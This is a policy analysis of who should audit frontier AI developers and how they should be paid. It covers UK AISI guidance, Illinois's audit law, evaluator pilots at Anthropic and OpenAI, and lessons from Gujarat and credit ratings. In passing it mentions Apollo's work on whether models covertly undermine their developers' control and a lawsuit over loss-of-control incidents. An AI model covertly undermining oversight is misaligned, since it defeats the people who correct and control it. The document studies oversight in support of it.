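An assessor could use the guidance to examine a firm that runs question-and-answer tests, but the guidance does not cover most of the work this market would need for frontier risks. It leaves out tests of agents, red-teaming, assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, uplift studies, writing new tests and interpreting results. AISI's cyber ranges, METR's time horizons and Apollo's studies of covert behaviour are outside its scope.

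The Network says that much of its advice also applies to agents, and that it may cover the other areas later. It chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably start with them. For now the guidance suits the recruitment company's CV tool better than Mythos Preview. One of the guidance's examples is a hiring system, where the tester has to ask whether the client cares more about missing good applicants or letting weak ones through.

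It also does not specify which practices a firm with little money should prioritise. An assessor would need to know this before refusing to approve a small firm for skipping some of them.

In its October post on technical best practice, AISI argued that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and that several existing safety practices have not kept up. It wants to help developers agree on better ones. Assurers could then check a developer against those shared practices instead of its own rules. The July guidance, by contrast, is for judging assurers. Neither document is compulsory.

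### The proposal to certify evaluators

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in November, proposed using government purchasing to give such requirements some force. Public bodies would choose from a list of firms that UKAS had certified against requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, such as the power grid. AISI would help write those requirements.

UKAS would need a slightly different role, since it usually accredits laboratories and certifiers. It could accredit a testing firm as a laboratory, or accredit another body that certifies testing firms.

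The national-security information that AISI uses in its own tests would give it an advantage in writing requirements. It could also set a practical examination, much as some laboratory schemes send every laboratory the same sample. For example, AISI might plant ten weaknesses in an open-weight model and ask each firm to find at least eight. A firm that finds 90% of weaknesses on average would pass about 93% of the time, a mediocre firm that finds 70% about 38%, and one that finds half about 5%. The examination would therefore need more than ten weaknesses to separate a mediocre firm from a good one.

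Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their plan would take AISI beyond its role as a security research body and require a deliberate political decision. AISI's stated reluctance to impose requirements concerned developers, so it is less of an obstacle than it seems. A firm that did not want government work could ignore the scheme. The NCSC already approves companies to test government systems, so a similar scheme might not need a new law, though ministers would have to change AISI's remit.

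AISI might not need many staff to examine firms. If 20 firms applied each year and two specialists spent three weeks on each, the work would occupy fewer than three full-time staff out of AISI's 100 or more. Keeping the examination up to date would be harder, because new models quickly make AISI's tests too easy. Public bodies also struggle to replace people who leave. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate British staff, and that slow security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long out of classified work.

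Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and suggest that less testing before release would free some of them. This would be a poor trade-off at present. Several private firms can test a power company's AI agent, but AISI is one of the few organisations that can test an unreleased model, and the only one of them that answers to the British government.

*Independence.* AISI needs the developers' goodwill and has partnerships with several of them, including an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI would be in an uncomfortable position if it decided which firms were fit to check its partners. It might also favour firms that work the way it does, for example by requiring Inspect where another program would do. Having UKAS decide on each firm would reduce these risks, but AISI would still have written the requirements.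 Publishing them in draft for firms, buyers and critics to comment on would reduce the risks further.

### A market worth hundreds of billions

Part of the case for the proposal is commercial. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the global assurance market could reach as much as $276 billion by 2030, and say Britain's could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by then.

The British figure has the wrong date, because DSIT's forecast of £18.8 billion was for 2035. At a steady rate of growth, that implies about £5 billion in 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the ecosystem around AISI and the 2023 summit with creating 12,500 jobs and adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. But these are DSIT's totals for all 524 suppliers in a survey published only a year after the summit, so most of those jobs and that output must have other causes.

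The global figure is the top of a range of projections. It covers an industry defined as running from model evaluations to verification technologies, which is far broader than testing, so the projection depends heavily on what is counted. It also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and how many decide to pay for checks.

Frontier testing would be a tiny part of such a market. If ten developers each paid $10 million a year for continuous auditing, more than Brundage and colleagues estimate it would cost, they would spend $100 million in total, about 0.04% of $276 billion. That could support several organisations the size of METR or Apollo, but it gives a large assurance company little commercial reason to learn to do the work.

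## Illinois's compulsory audits and who should pay the auditor

A law can make developers buy audits they otherwise would not. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, signed Senate Bill 315, which will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do this. Accounts differ on whether New York's law also requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, whereas Levi and colleagues write that only Illinois requires an audit at all.

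### What the auditor has to check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Probably only a handful of companies currently meet both conditions, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Google DeepMind, though based in London, would probably qualify because Google's revenue counts towards the threshold.

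From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a model, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

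The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, explains any important deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to run the model or to judge whether the company's thresholds are right, so the audit resembles ISO/IEC 42001 certification more than AISI's testing.

The audit could go further than a certificate, because the section that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly claims that its model gives little help to hackers, a conscientious auditor has reason to ask whether the tests support the claim. A less conscientious auditor could accept that the developer made the claim in good faith, which the Act allows as an excuse.

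The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for auditing company accounts, but frontier safety has no equivalent. TechNet, a technology industry lobby group, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. TechNet's objection is strong if auditors have to judge whether a model is safe enough, but much weaker if they check whether a company followed what it had published, a kind of check accountants do routinely.

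### The independence rules

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The Act has several rules to limit the resulting conflict of interest.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The developer hires a third party each year | No state body approves auditors, and a developer may keep or replace one as it likes |
| Payment | The fee may not depend on the results | The developer's decision about next year's contract may depend on them |
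| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Whether a separate consultancy contract counts |
| Competence | The auditor must have employed or contracted people with expertise in frontier safety | How much expertise is enough |
| Access | The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Whether "materials" includes the model itself |
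| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The developer makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify them |

The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. These rules reasonably protect trade secrets, but they make the auditor's work harder to check afterwards.

The penalty for not having an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with moderate assurance costs about $1 million or more, so the first fine might cost a developer no more than the audit. Developers probably care more about their reputations than about the fine, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

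### European and Californian alternatives

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to AISI's work because it calls for outside evaluators to test the model itself. Besides the exception for a shortage of qualified evaluators, the code excuses a developer whose model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process. The Illinois law has no exception for a shortage, which gives developers a reason to help new audit firms grow, but also a reason to hire a weak one if the deadline is close. The code also applies only to companies that choose to sign it, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

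California has considered ways of vetting auditors. Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. Assembly Bill 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol on a public register, where people could also report misconduct. A register would have been useful in Illinois, where nobody checks an auditor's competence before it starts work.

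### The voluntary pledges of September 2026

Some developers promised outside scrutiny ahead of 2028. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

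Contracts were harder to agree on than principles. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and by 8 October its position had apparently softened.

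Anthropic announced the first arrangement a week later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table also draws on a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

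| Host | Evaluator | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Six staff with offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope, and Anthropic must approve publication |
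| Anthropic | Faculty, the London company, now part of Accenture | Evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of model behaviour | Anthropic pays; in October the two were still settling access and reporting |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Finding out whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | Focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
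| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish |

METR's terms with Anthropic are the strongest published. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits to METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR had weaker terms with OpenAI in June, when the company could block some of its conclusions.

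Apollo's terms are more restrictive. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo includes. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. This right matters because readers who know what the evaluators could not see are less likely to treat their report as proof of safety.

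In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (28 November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The published terms support him. A four-month project on agreed claims is a substantial test, but unlike an employee, an evaluator would need permission to follow a suspicion into another part of the company.

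Accenture is the most awkward case. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since partnering in December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on one client as a small non-profit might, but it would risk more than the audit fee by embarrassing Anthropic. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

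### How a paid auditor becomes lenient

The prospect of renewal can make an auditor lenient without a bribe or a conscious lie. Suppose an audit earns a firm $1 million a year, and the developer renews the contract 90% of the time after a clean report and 50% of the time after a critical one. A firm that always writes clean reports can expect about nine renewals, while a firm that always writes critical ones can expect one. The Illinois rule against tying the fee to the results does not change this calculation, because the annual fee is already the same whatever the report finds.

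The pressure is likely to affect small decisions, such as whether the auditor describes a fault as minor, accepts a sample that the client selected or drops a test that would take another week. Clients can also look for a more accommodating firm. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent this, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's list of protocols for its pilots includes waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

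An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, still depends on the developer for access to its next model. But good evaluators are scarce. A developer that publicly broke with METR would struggle to find an equally respected replacement, so METR may have more freedom to criticise than an ordinary audit firm.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing who pays makes auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to commission yearly audits of their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who sent their reports to the state's pollution regulator. Gujarat already limited how many plants an auditor could take on and how long it could keep a client.

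Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They put about half of the plants, selected at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- A separate technical team went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
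- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' re-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

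Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with how much plants typically differ from one another. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because their owners had started to worry that the regulator would learn how much they really polluted.

The same firms often worked under both systems and reported differently in each, so it is hard to argue that the reform worked by attracting more honest people. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the re-checks mattered most. A government that copied only the cheapest of them might see a much smaller effect.

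### A change at a credit-rating agency

Pollution readings are easier to verify than a judgement about a frontier model. Credit ratings are a closer comparison because a rating is an opinion about a future default. The credit rating market is also similar, with few raters and large repeat clients.

Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, but rose to the same level after the change. The rise was concentrated in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those that promised larger fees.

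This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since other things were changing in the bond market in the 1970s. The higher ratings may also not have been wrong, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before. But the pattern across bonds is hard to explain without the fees. It suggests a small number of well-known raters with reputations to protect can still become more generous to the companies that pay them.

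Charging the users of a rating is also a problem, because they can share it with people who have not paid. A common explanation for the rating agencies' switch to charging issuers is that photocopiers made this easy. If a group of banks paid for an audit of a frontier model, other banks would soon know the result, so each would prefer to let somebody else pay.

### What carries over to frontier AI

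Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest arrangement to transfer. If ten developers each had $500 million in revenue, a 0.2% levy would raise $10 million a year, enough to buy each of them an audit at about $1 million. The real developers' combined revenue is much higher, so the same rate would raise much more, or the rate could be lower. Illinois already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its law. The legislature could amend the law to add the auditors' fees to this charge and let a state body sign the contracts.

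Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, industry levies and business customers as other possible sources of payment, but decline to recommend any of them because there is so little evidence about which works. Their caution is fair, although the results from Gujarat are a reason to make pools one of the first options to trial.

Random assignment would be much harder. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who did roughly the same job, whereas frontier evaluators specialise. Random assignment could send SecureBio to look for deception and Apollo to assess biological weapons, which would be impartial but useless. There are also too few evaluators. Six people are between 12% and 29% of METR's staff, and between 30% and 40% of Apollo's, on Brundage and colleagues' estimates of their size in January. One proposal in the talks with developers was to stop evaluators from working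 inside two companies at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule presumably applies to individuals, and METR would need a separate team for each company.

A public body could choose the evaluator instead. The developer could no longer reward a lenient firm, and the evaluator would still have the right skills. But the choice would depend on the public body's judgement and independence, whereas random assignment would not.

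Re-checking is valuable but needs a different design. If ten audits took place each year and the agency repeated one in five, an auditor that wrote a single lenient report would have an 80% chance of avoiding a re-check. Repeating a small part of every audit, such as a few tests or interviews, would be better. Disagreements would also be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where a second reading of a chimney's emissions shows fairly clearly who was wrong, because two competent testers of a frontier model may reach different conclusions.

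Finally, the factories had a legal limit, and a regulator could punish them for exceeding it. An honest report that a frontier model is dangerous would have less effect where there is no such limit.

### Demand from British defence and infrastructure

No British law requires audits of frontier developers, so they happen only if someone chooses to commission them. *Assuring growth* (2024), by the London think tank the Social Market Foundation, proposed a three-year plan to introduce mandatory AI assurance standards, along with £50 million for prizes and payments for reaching technical goals. The government's Roadmap, published a year later, relied on voluntary measures.

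The state could create demand through its own purchasing. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) studied this for the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, using published guidance and 15 interviews with officials and companies. They found that the need to check suppliers' claims and the danger of serious errors drive demand. Shortages of skilled staff push organisations towards outside firms.

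Organisations differ widely in how much they use outside firms for assurance. One intelligence organisation does nearly all of its assurance itself and uses external tools only for special tasks. Several interviewees in defence called outside assurance "critical", because the armed forces lack the people to do it alone. The police asked the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, which subcontracted a private company.

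This suggests that national security bodies may not pay for private frontier testing. The organisations that best understand dangerous capabilities tend to have their own testers. Those that buy more assurance mostly need to know whether a particular system works, as the police did with facial recognition. Such contracts help a firm build a business, but they do not involve frontier testing.

Procurement is also slow, and secrecy prevents some organisations from explaining their needs to the whole market. Police officials described going back to the same few vetted companies, and a specialist like Apollo might struggle to become one of them even with the right expertise. One interviewee proposed a more promising model, in which the government sets the criteria and thresholds, private firms assure systems against them, and the government then validates the results itself or through another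 third party. This would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, and would also suit power companies and other infrastructure operators.

The Ministry of Defence could go further and refuse to buy products built on models that have not been independently audited. A British contract is small compared with a frontier developer's worldwide revenue, so the threat would work best if allies adopted the same rule.

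### Insurers, deployers and foreign clients

In principle, insurers have an incentive to assess risks accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate a risk. An insurer could appoint the auditor and set the premium according to the findings. The liability to insure is growing. ITPro reports that in November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 loss-of-control incidents.

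Insurers are most comfortable with losses that happen often enough to measure. They could learn from experience how much a faulty hospital AI scribe costs, but they have no such record for catastrophes caused by frontier models, and the losses from one incident could exceed any policy's limit. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly and to require frontier developers to show explicit cover when they bid for public contracts. Until then, insurers are more likely to pay for checks on ordinary business products than for frontier audits.

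Deployers have less influence individually. A British bank cannot make an American developer accept an auditor, though it can ask to see the reports that Illinois will require. The National Law Review expects the Illinois law to change vendor contracts and the checks that companies make before buying. British buyers will benefit from this without paying for it, but British audit firms will make no sale unless a buyer also wants somebody to test the finished product.

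Selling audits abroad may therefore be the most realistic source of frontier work for British firms. The Illinois law does not require an American auditor, and a firm could qualify by contracting the necessary experts. Faculty and Apollo already work with American developers. But Illinois would support only a small industry. Ten audits at $1 million each would bring in roughly £7.5 million, enough to pay the salaries of three to seven teams of ten at Apollo's advertised rates. American firms will compete for all of that work, and they are less exposed to White House restrictions on access.

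The government could test a better way to pay auditors before Parliament passes any law. Developers already accept outside evaluators in principle. The government could offer to fund one private team at a willing developer, with Google DeepMind a convenient first choice. AISI would choose the team, and a different tester would repeat part of its work. Salaries for a ten-person team would cost 1.5% to 3% of AISI's annual budget. The developer could still refuse access, but it would have no say over the evaluators' next contract.
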